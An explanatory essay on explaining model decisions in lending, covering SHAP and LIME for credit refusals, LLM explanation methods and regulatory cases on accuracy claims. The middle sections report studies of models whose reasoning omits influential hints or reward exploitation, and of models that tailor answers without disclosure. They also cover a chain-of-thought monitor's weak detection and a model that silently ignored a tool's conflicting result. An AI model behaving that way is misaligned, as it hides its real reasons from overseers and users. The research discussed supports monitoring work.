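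Explanation methods can also give different answers when nobody is cheating. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The disagreements were generally stronger on the German Credit dataset, which has 20 inputs.

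Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that the methods agree more. That would make the explanations easier to use, but two methods with the same flaw can agree on a wrong reason.

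### A proof that attributions can be no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can infer from an attribution about small changes to the input, such as whether slightly more income would raise or lower the predicted risk. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference average. It is linear if, given a model that sums separate effects, it treats each input as if it were alone.

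Let specificity be the user's worst-case chance of answering correctly when the risk rises, and sensitivity the same when it falls. For any reasonably flexible class of models,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\;\leq\;1$$

A coin toss already achieves one half plus one half. In the proof, the model's behavior near the applicant stays fixed, while changes to the model far away from her can give the attribution any value. The problem appears even with a single input. If people who use 30 percent and 90 percent of their card limits have equal predicted risk, but people in between have lower risk, SHAP gives an applicant at 90 percent a contribution of zero relative to a reference at 30, even though she could lower her risk by cutting her card use to 80 percent.

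This is a worst case, and the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested 20 examples per network. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME did much better on some of the tables, and so did the gradient, which simply measures how steeply the output changes at the applicant's own values.

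The proposed alternative is to query the model directly, many times. To find out whether any of ten inputs affects the output near a given case, a user needs about 20,000 queries to catch over 90 percent of real effects with no false alarms. The guarantee assumes that the output changes gradually, but scores from models built from decision trees move in jumps.

The theorem is less of a problem for refusal letters than it seems, because a letter explains why the lender refused this applicant while approving others, who may be quite different from her. It doesn't have to predict how a slightly lower balance would affect the decision. But many applicants will read "high card balances" as advice to pay some of them off, and a SHAP value doesn't support that advice until the lender has tested whether doing so would help.

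### Tests on real credit models

The most relevant experiment is in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the nonprofit FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. They trained models on American credit bureau records and treated anyone with a predicted default risk above 10 percent as refused. For each of 3,000 refused applicants, nine commercial and open-source tools each named four inputs as the drivers of the refusal.

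Nobody knew the true drivers, so the researchers used two indirect tests. They looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If the model approved those people, something else must have caused the refusal. They also shifted the four inputs, where possible in the applicant's favor, and recorded how far her predicted risk fell. The averages for the complex models, which had hundreds of inputs, were as follows:

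| How the tool chose the four inputs | Similar applicants approved | Change in predicted risk | Refused applicants then approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive contributions | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

SHAP did clearly better than chance on the matching test, while LIME did only a little better. Bilodeau and colleagues found the reverse on some tables, probably because they asked a different question. They asked about small changes to an applicant's data, while the matching test compares the applicant with other people. LIME did much better with a simple logistic regression, where changing the inputs it named cut predicted risk by 12 points, against 7 for SHAP.

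A seemingly minor setting, how the SHAP tools ranked inputs, mattered a good deal. Two of the tools ranked inputs by the absolute size of their effect, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the risk. With those tools, the model approved between 15 and 24 percent of the similar applicants. That isn't surprising, since such a tool can list a long, spotless mortgage record as a reason for refusal merely because it had a large effect.

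Even the tools that performed well selected somewhat different inputs. On the complex models, those using positive SHAP contributions had on average 1.8 of their four inputs in common. Much of the difference came from near-duplicates, such as two measures of monthly balances, and overlap rose when the researchers grouped the inputs into broader categories. They couldn't test the last step, turning inputs into the reasons that applicants read, because the credit bureau had masked some of the input descriptions.

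The researchers also asked the companies for a feasible path to approval within a year. Some companies started with the inputs that had the largest SHAP values and adjusted them until the model approved the applicant. Others used algorithms that search for the fewest and smallest changes, excluding impossible ones such as a shorter credit history. With the complex models, a few changes were often not enough unless they were impractically large. Many refused applicants may therefore have no short and realistic counterfactual. Even a realistic one may fail in practice, for example if applicants pay off their cards with a personal loan that the model also counts against them.

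### What 2025 and 2026 have added

Recent work has mostly exposed the choices that shape an explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) finds that routine data preparation can change the explanation. In its loan example, the model refuses the applicant whether ages are recorded in bands or exact years, but the explanation differs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, card balance and card utilization can carry nearly the same information, so training can produce two equally accurate models, one relying more on balance and the other more on utilization. A faithful ranking puts balance first for one model and utilization first for the other, but a stable ranking must give the same order for both, and a complete ranking must place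 one input above the other. The core argument takes four lines, and the paper includes a version checked by the proof software Lean.

A lender can avoid the problem by giving up completeness and treating the two inputs as one reason, "card use". It could also give up stability, since a refusal letter only has to describe the model that made the decision. But then an applicant who reapplies after a routine retraining might get a different reason even though her finances haven't changed.

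Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that published scores for an explanation's faithfulness to the model can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal notices. The method groups related inputs and picks the groups with the largest Shapley values.

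In one example, a credit model adds up risk in log-odds, as many credit models do. A short credit history and high card use together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and card use, so a letter with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would remove 4, more than correcting either of the named problems. If the card balance was a reporting error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

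Two common faithfulness tests give opposite results in this case. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when the named factors are removed. A letter naming card use and missed payments does better on this test than the Shapley letter, with a drop of 7 against 5.5. Sufficiency measures how much of the score the named factors preserve on their own. The Shapley letter does better on this test, with 5.5 preserved against 3.

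Ranking each factor by what removing it alone would achieve doesn't always work. If a model imposes a penalty when either of two problems is present, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so neither would be listed as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the lender has to justify its choice by the purpose of the letter, and they don't offer a formula to replace the Shapley rule.

### Rudin's alternative: use a model people can read

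Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article that firms should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use inherently interpretable models instead. Examples include short decision trees and generalized additive models, which add up a separate, visible effect for each input. Her main argument is that an explanation that matched the model on every application would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where.

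This is a strong objection to LIME, which substitutes another model. It is weaker against exact Shapley values and tested counterfactuals, which come from the original model's outputs. These mislead people mainly because they show something different from what the reader wanted to know.

Rudin also argues that firms usually don't have to give up accuracy to use an interpretable model, at least on tables of meaningful inputs like income and missed payments. Her best-known example is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and prior offenses, that predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system.

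Krishna and colleagues write that complex models are often more accurate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use such models, with safeguards, where they perform better. They also cite 2025 research that constrains a credit model's logic during training, aiming to improve both its predictions and its interpretability.

A readable model can be less accurate, as the small example shows. Suppose its four groups contain equal numbers of applicants. The best model that adds a fixed number of points for each problem would put the risk for people with only high card use at 22.5 percent and refuse them, while the original model puts it at 18 percent and approves them. A tree with two questions would reproduce all four risks exactly and be easy to read. With hundreds of inputs and many interactions, though, a tree that captured everything would be too large to read. The loss of accuracy therefore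 depends on the data, and a lender has to measure it by training a readable model and an opaque one on the same loans and comparing their errors on loans not used to train either.

If the loss is negligible, I think Rudin is clearly right, because the lender would be accepting all the problems above for almost no benefit. If the loss is substantial, the lender has to weigh those problems against the harm to people whom a cruder model would wrongly refuse or burden with loans they can't repay.

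Even when a model is readable, the main reason for its decision can depend on the reference group, as it does in the four-cell table. Lenders had this problem with simple scorecards long before machine learning. The official commentary on Regulation B gives two example methods for scorecards. The lender may compare the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants.

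### Which reasons can go in the letter

Shapley values can support a refusal letter if the lender computes them on the model that made the decision, groups related inputs and uses only positive contributions. The best reference group is usually people who narrowly passed. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line because the letter should show where the applicant fell short of approval. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a much stronger profile, at the favorable 75th percentile on every input. An applicant compared with that profile may appear to fall short on inputs where many approved borrowers also fall short.

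Given the results on credit data, LIME shouldn't be the only source of reasons for a complex model's decisions. A tested counterfactual works well as an addition, particularly where the law expects the lender to explain how different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual alone is a poor way to pick the principal reasons, because the search could have found a different one.

Many conflicts disappear if the letter can give more than one reason. The applicant in the small example should be told about both her card use and her short history, and then it hardly matters which got 17 points. The choice matters when there are more candidate reasons than the letter can list. Before sending the letter, the lender should therefore reset each candidate factor to an approved applicant's value, alone and in combination with the others, and rerun the model. If resetting a factor missing from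 the letter would have reversed the refusal, someone should review the case.

For each refusal, the lender should keep the model version, the inputs as scored, the reference group and the way it grouped the inputs. It should also record whether it divided up probabilities or log-odds, since averaging on the two scales gives different results. To check stability, it can redraw the reference group, repeat any random sampling and note how often the leading reasons change. It should also compare at least two methods, counting agreement by group of inputs so that two methods citing near-duplicate inputs are not counted as disagreeing. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a template for disclosing instability.

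The lender also needs to decide in advance, and write down, what to do when the checks disagree. Otherwise, if one method points to an applicant's address and another to her card balances, staff can pick whichever is less embarrassing.

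## Can anyone explain an answer given by a large language model?

A refusal letter explains one result, which the scoring model computed from a few hundred named inputs. A chatbot's answer is harder to explain because its input is several pages of text, including the customer's question, the lender's instructions and the fee schedule. Feature attribution can divide credit for an answer among the words of the input, but the result still depends on choices such as the reference text.

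Suppose the lender's chatbot tells a customer that the late fee on her car loan is 25 dollars, when the fee schedule lists 35. To find out why, the lender could ask the model, read the reasoning it wrote before answering, or check the source it cited. Someone with access to the model's parameters could also examine the numbers it computes while producing the answer.

### Asking the model for its reasons

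Anyone can ask a chatbot how it arrived at a figure. The model answers as it does any question, by writing text that is likely to follow the conversation so far, so its explanation may not match the computation that produced the figure.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model's explanation of its answer didn't match how it had computed it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, correctly added 36 and 59. When asked how, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. The researchers traced the computation and found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learned to add in some other way.

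So if the customer asks about the 25 dollars, the chatbot may well attribute the figure to an outdated price list that doesn't exist. The reply is still worth reading, because staff can check whether the documents include such a list.

### Reading the written reasoning

Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is more promising than an explanation written afterwards, since the reasoning is part of the input from which the model computes its answer. But the reasoning could still leave out whatever determined the answer.

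In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favored it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. When further training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

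*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered a lot. Models acknowledged 79 percent of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 36 percent of those that referred to an answer the model had supposedly given before.

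DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were blunter, and he counted a broader range of responses as acknowledging them. He also reached the model through an outside service, which may have updated it since Anthropic's test. Grading the same transcripts by a second method raised his overall figure from 70 to 83 percent. These percentages are therefore useful for comparing models within one study, but a lender shouldn't read them as the probability that a given piece of reasoning is complete.

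The final answers mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning did. In a rougher keyword search, Young found references to it in about 88 percent of the reasoning passages and 29 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suspects that models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that the prompt required them to select exactly one answer, which left little reason to discuss hints. Either way, a lender that receives only the answer misses most of the evidence.

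*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is fair, because an account can omit one influence and be right about the others. But such an account doesn't help the lender much if the omitted influence produced the wrong fee.

Another kind of test checks whether the written steps affect the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time from 16 models' work on sentiment classification and school mathematics. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, a deletion changed the answer less than 18 percent of the time. Two models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, depended much more on their steps. A low rate of changed answers doesn't prove that the steps are irrelevant, since a model may be able to fill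 in a missing step from the ones around it. But the test needs no access to the model's internals and costs one or two dollars per model and task, so a lender could run it on its own fee questions.

### When the influence arrives in a document

The hints in these tests came with the question. A lender's chatbot gets much of its information from tools that look up documents and account records, and models' written reasoning is less complete when information arrives that way. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. Each scenario posed a contestable question, such as how to vote on resettling Afghan refugees in a county, and included evidence of the user's leanings. Identically worded evidence appeared either in the user's message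 or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary ("explicit") or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

The researchers counted how often an answer took the user's side although the reasoning recorded no decision to tailor it:

$$\text{unrecorded tailoring} = \text{share of answers that follow the preference} \times (1 - \text{share of those whose reasoning records the decision})$$

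If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 40 percent of those, then 30 percent of all answers are tailored without the reasoning recording it. On all 15 models, this share was higher when the preference arrived through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. It was also higher with raw material than with summaries in 28 of 30 comparisons.

One remedy is to instruct the model to name the source of each piece of information and state how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tools and messages on seven models and widened it on four. On the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because their reasoning disclosed less about preferences in the user's message, which is no improvement. Telling models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either.

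Gema and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. Also showing it the reasoning raised its score by at most 0.02 when the preferences appeared in messages, and by no detectable amount when they came from tools. By contrast, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) holds that monitoring the reasoning for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Both can be true, because a model that needs several steps to carry out a forbidden plan is more likely to write down what it is doing than a model that simply leans toward a customer's apparent wishes.

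Newer models aren't necessarily easier to understand. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor that model's reasoning compared with its predecessors.

### Checking the source it cites

The lender can instruct the chatbot to cite the source passage for each figure. Staff or software can then check the figure against the passage, which is often enough for a question about fees. If the cited schedule lists a fee of 35 dollars, the answer of 25 is wrong, regardless of how the model produced it.

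A citation doesn't prove that the model used the source. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that the model had worked out 491 before the tool ran and relied on that figure. A user would reasonably have assumed that the number came from the tool. The model's figure was right in this case, but a chatbot that used a remembered fee instead of the current schedule would mislead customers in the same way.

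The lender can test for this by altering the schedule instead of removing it. It changes the fee in a test copy to one that appears nowhere else, say 41 dollars, and asks the question 50 times. If the answers stay at 25, the figure is not coming from the schedule.

### Probing the activations

The remaining methods require the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to read one piece of information from them. The researcher runs the model on labeled examples, records the activations $h$ at some layer, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

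$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used this method on Gemma 2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. They asked it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer on, yet the model still made up answers to most of the questions about invented things. The researchers then found a direction in the activations that would make the model decline to answer. It was nearly at a right angle (about 83 degrees) to the direction that best detected invented names. Pushing the activations along another detecting direction made the model decline less often.

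A successful probe therefore shows that information was available inside the model, but not that the model used it. If a probe could read "35 dollars" from the chatbot's activations while the chatbot wrote 25, the lender would know that the model had encoded the figure from the schedule, but not why the chatbot gave a different one.

Activations are also a limited guide to truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, so a false answer built on real associations can look much like a true one. In its experiments, models were trained to decline to answer when their falsehoods lacked such associations. They then declined only 28 percent of the time when their falsehoods had them. Training directly on falsehoods with such associations raised this to only 33 percent. This matters for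 using probes to detect hallucinations, which a later section covers.

### Tracing the computation

A single neuron in a language model typically responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary,

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{with training that minimizes } \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

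where $d_j$ is a direction in the activations (a "feature"), $z_j$ is how strongly it is present, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. One might respond to Texas, another to requests for a capital city.

To see how features produce an answer, Anthropic's researchers developed circuit tracing, which *Circuit Tracing* sets out. They train a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the model's layers of neurons, and obtain a replacement model made of features. For one prompt, they draw an attribution graph whose arrows show how much each feature contributed to the next. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the weight of an arrow from feature $s$ to target $t$ as

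$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

the activation of the source times its linear influence on the target. "Error nodes" stand for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested their hypotheses by changing features in the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph showed Texas as an intermediate step. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

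### Why a model recalls, declines or invents

Their most relevant finding for a chatbot concerns questions about people. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it could find no record of him. The graph showed a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answered "basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

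A similar mechanism seems to produce some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. It had recognized his name, which weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, even though it lacked the fact it needed. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The same could happen with a large lender whose name appears often in the training text but whose late fee never does, although nobody has traced that case.

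The evidence for this mechanism has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. In the small models that Galeone and colleagues studied, the signal for an invented name barely affected whether the model declined. Most importantly, Anthropic's team got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

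### Reproductions and a failed check

Other groups have since rebuilt the method. In an August 2025 post with researchers from several organizations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that reproductions on small open-weight models recovered many of the original findings. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* replicated the method on the way GPT-2, a much older model, compares numbers. The joint post also describes serious limits. A graph shows how a model added 57 and 39, but not how it adds in general. Error nodes are also often so common that nobody can follow the important paths.

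Long prompts are another obstacle. *CodeCircuit* (2026) traced a model with two billion parameters on a single graphics processor and skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters, a limit the lender's fee schedule alone would exceed.

Labeling graphs is starting to take less human effort. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features, and it recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process of describing the graphs. Both teams could check their results against circuits that people already understood, but nobody would have such a circuit to check against for an unexplained late fee.

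Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raise a more basic doubt about whether autoencoders find a model's real features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. In the more realistic of two settings, all four reproduced about 71 percent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 percent. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random, frozen components scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how readable their features were, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. So a tidy label and a good score don't show that a feature is a real unit of the model's computation, though getting "Sacramento" after a swap is still evidence about that one answer.

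### Turning activations into English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a natural language autoencoder that uses two modified copies of the model instead of the dictionary. One copy turns an activation into a short English description, and the other estimates the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and the finished systems recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

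The method has already solved a practical problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native speaker of that language, which led Anthropic to find faulty training examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. But the descriptions often contain made-up details, such as sources that the text never mentions. The researchers therefore read them for recurring themes and confirm anything important by another method.

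Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training rewards the wrong thing, because a description can carry enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. A loan number similarly identifies a file without describing the borrower. They are right about the training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that it doesn't require a description to relate to the activation's meaning. But the faulty training examples were real, so the descriptions seem to be useful for deciding where to investigate, even if that is less than explaining an answer.

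### What the lender gets when it rents

Anthropic could do all this because it had the model's parameters, activations and training data. A firm that rents a model normally gets none of them. It sees only the text it sends and receives, so it can run little beyond the tests that change the input. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that answer plain questions about another model's activations. These could help a lender without specialists, but only if it had access to the activations.

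The lender may not even be able to see the model's full written reasoning. Some providers return only a summary, which is also generated text and may omit the one sentence that mattered. The experiments on open-weight models used the full reasoning, so the lender can't use their results to judge how faithful a summary is. The provider may also replace the model without changing its name, so a rerun next month could test a different model from the one that misquoted the fee.

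Provider documentation fills part of the gap. OpenAI now reports monitorability in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and known limits, and has released much of the test suite for others to use. This can help a lender decide how much weight to give a model's reasoning and whether a new version's reasoning is harder to monitor than the old one's. But a system card describes a model in general and will not mention details of an individual case, such as the late fee. OpenAI also cautions in the GPT-6 Astra system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

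A contract can be more specific. The lender could ask for a fixed model version, a version identifier with every answer, notice before any change, and a period in which the old version stays available for reruns. It could also ask the provider to keep the full reasoning for a set time and to investigate serious errors on request, using its internal tools. A small lender may not have the bargaining power for all this, and no contract can oblige a provider to deliver an explanation that its own researchers can't produce. A later section covers what supervisors expect of banks that rely on outside models.

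The lender could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers. It would then have access to the activations, and the model would change only if the lender's staff changed it. The lender would usually still lack the training data, and it would need people who can use the tools.

### Settling one wrong answer

For the 25-dollar answer, the questions divide roughly as follows.

| Question | Who can settle it | How |
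|---|---|---|
| Did the model receive the current fee schedule? | Lender | Read the logged request |
| Does the error recur? | Lender | Send the same request 50 times |
| Did another document supply the 25 dollars? | Lender | Remove or alter the documents one at a time |
| Did the model change last week? | Provider | Check the version history |
| Does the training data contain the 25 dollars? | Provider | Search the data |
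| Did the activations register the 35 dollars anyway? | Provider | Use probes or an autoencoder |

The lender's own tests will often be enough. Suppose staff see in the request log that the search tool returned last year's price list along with the current schedule, and the error disappears when they remove the old list. They then know what the answer depended on and how to correct it, without looking inside the model.

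An error is harder to explain when it appears in 3 of 50 reruns with the correct schedule in place. The model then gives the wrong figure some probability every time, and this customer received it by chance. The lender can measure that probability and try to reduce it by rewording its instructions, but it can't find out why the model gives 25 dollars any probability.

If the chatbot also says 25 dollars when it has no documents, the lender may suspect that the figure came from an old web page in the training data. Only the provider can search for such a page, and finding one wouldn't prove that it was the source, because 25 dollars is a plausible late fee that the model could have guessed. To tell memory from a guess, the provider would have to trace the model's computation with a method that has worked on about a quarter of prompts, most of them much shorter than this one.

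All of these tests depend on the lender having saved the exact request, the retrieved documents, the settings, the version identifier and any reasoning the model returned. If it kept only the customer's complaint, it can't even establish whether the model was given the right fee.

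## How much testing supports a claim that a model is reliable?

Firms can count a model's wrong answers even when they can't explain them, and some advertise the results. American authorities have taken action against two companies over such figures. One had advertised an extremely low error rate, and the other an accuracy figure from tests on the wrong kind of text.

### Pieces Technologies: one severe error in 100,000

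Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarizes patients' records and drafts clinical notes. The software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. These are the same number, so hospitals couldn't tell from the figures how "critical" differed from "severe". In an August press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) had put the severe rate at less than 0.1 percent, a hundred times higher, and said it was "on track" for less than one error in a million summaries.

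The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, in violation of the state's consumer protection law. The two sides had settled by late August 2024, and Paxton announced the settlement on September 18. The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, which the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* section describes as a written undertaking that needs a district court's approval.

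Pieces paid nothing under the settlement. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) reports that for five years, whenever the company advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, or retain an independent auditor. It must also tell customers about the software's limitations and any harmful uses that it knows of or could reasonably discover. Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024) adds that the company may not make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy or its measurement methods.

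Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which it said doesn't mention the safety of its products. Paxton's office did not answer Healthcare Dive's questions about how it investigated, so outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right.

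The company told Healthcare Dive that it looks for severe errors by picking summaries at random and having a second AI compare them with the medical records. The second AI flags any summary that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews the flagged summaries. On this description, a severe error that the second AI misses is never sent for physician review, so the measured rate is too low.

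### Workado: 98 percent accurate on the wrong text

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that guesses whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It advertised 98.3 percent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems, and said the tool had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. According to the *Complaint* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, Workado used a free model, without further training, that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

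Workado ran no tests of its own either. It took the 98.3 percent from the students' results on academic text. The students had also published results for a mix of human and AI writing that wasn't academic, where the model classified at best 74.5 percent of the texts correctly. It recognized only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts.

In its press release, the FTC presented the last figure as the tool's accuracy on general text and said it did "no better than a coin toss". That is slightly unfair, because a coin toss would also label half of the human texts as AI. The tool missed nearly half of the AI text, but if the mix was half human and half AI, and both figures come from the same test, it classified about 96 percent of the human texts correctly. A customer could not learn about this difference from a single accuracy figure.

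The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well it detects AI content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" each time it makes them. Qualified people must have produced this evidence, such as tests, objectively and with methods their profession accepts. Workado must keep the test data and protocols, a record of how it kept training data out of the test, its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected use, and any evidence that contradicts the claim. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088.

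Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well, but it declined, saying the ban on unsupported claims was enough. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had described a duty to publish a statement of the supporting evidence within a day of making a claim, but the final order omits it. The Texas settlement does more for customers, since they can see how Pieces calculated its figures or rely on an auditor.

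### The rule behind the order

In a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision, the FTC said that advertisers need a reasonable basis for every objective claim before they publish it. An advertiser without one breaks the law even if the claim later turns out to be true. The FTC reasons that an objective claim implies the advertiser has grounds for it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew it had none. The FTC may consider later evidence, for example when deciding whether to bring a case, but a company can't use new tests to replace the ones it should have run before publishing.

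An advertisement that says "tests prove" needs at least the tests it mentions. For other claims, the amount of evidence depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* demands scientific evidence for claims about health benefits or safety features. (A later section covers the FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy.)

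None of these documents sets a sample size. For a claim about an error rate, though, statistics gives a fairly definite minimum.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose reviewers check $n$ outputs, picked at random, and find no errors. If the true error rate is $p$ and errors occur independently, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

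$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

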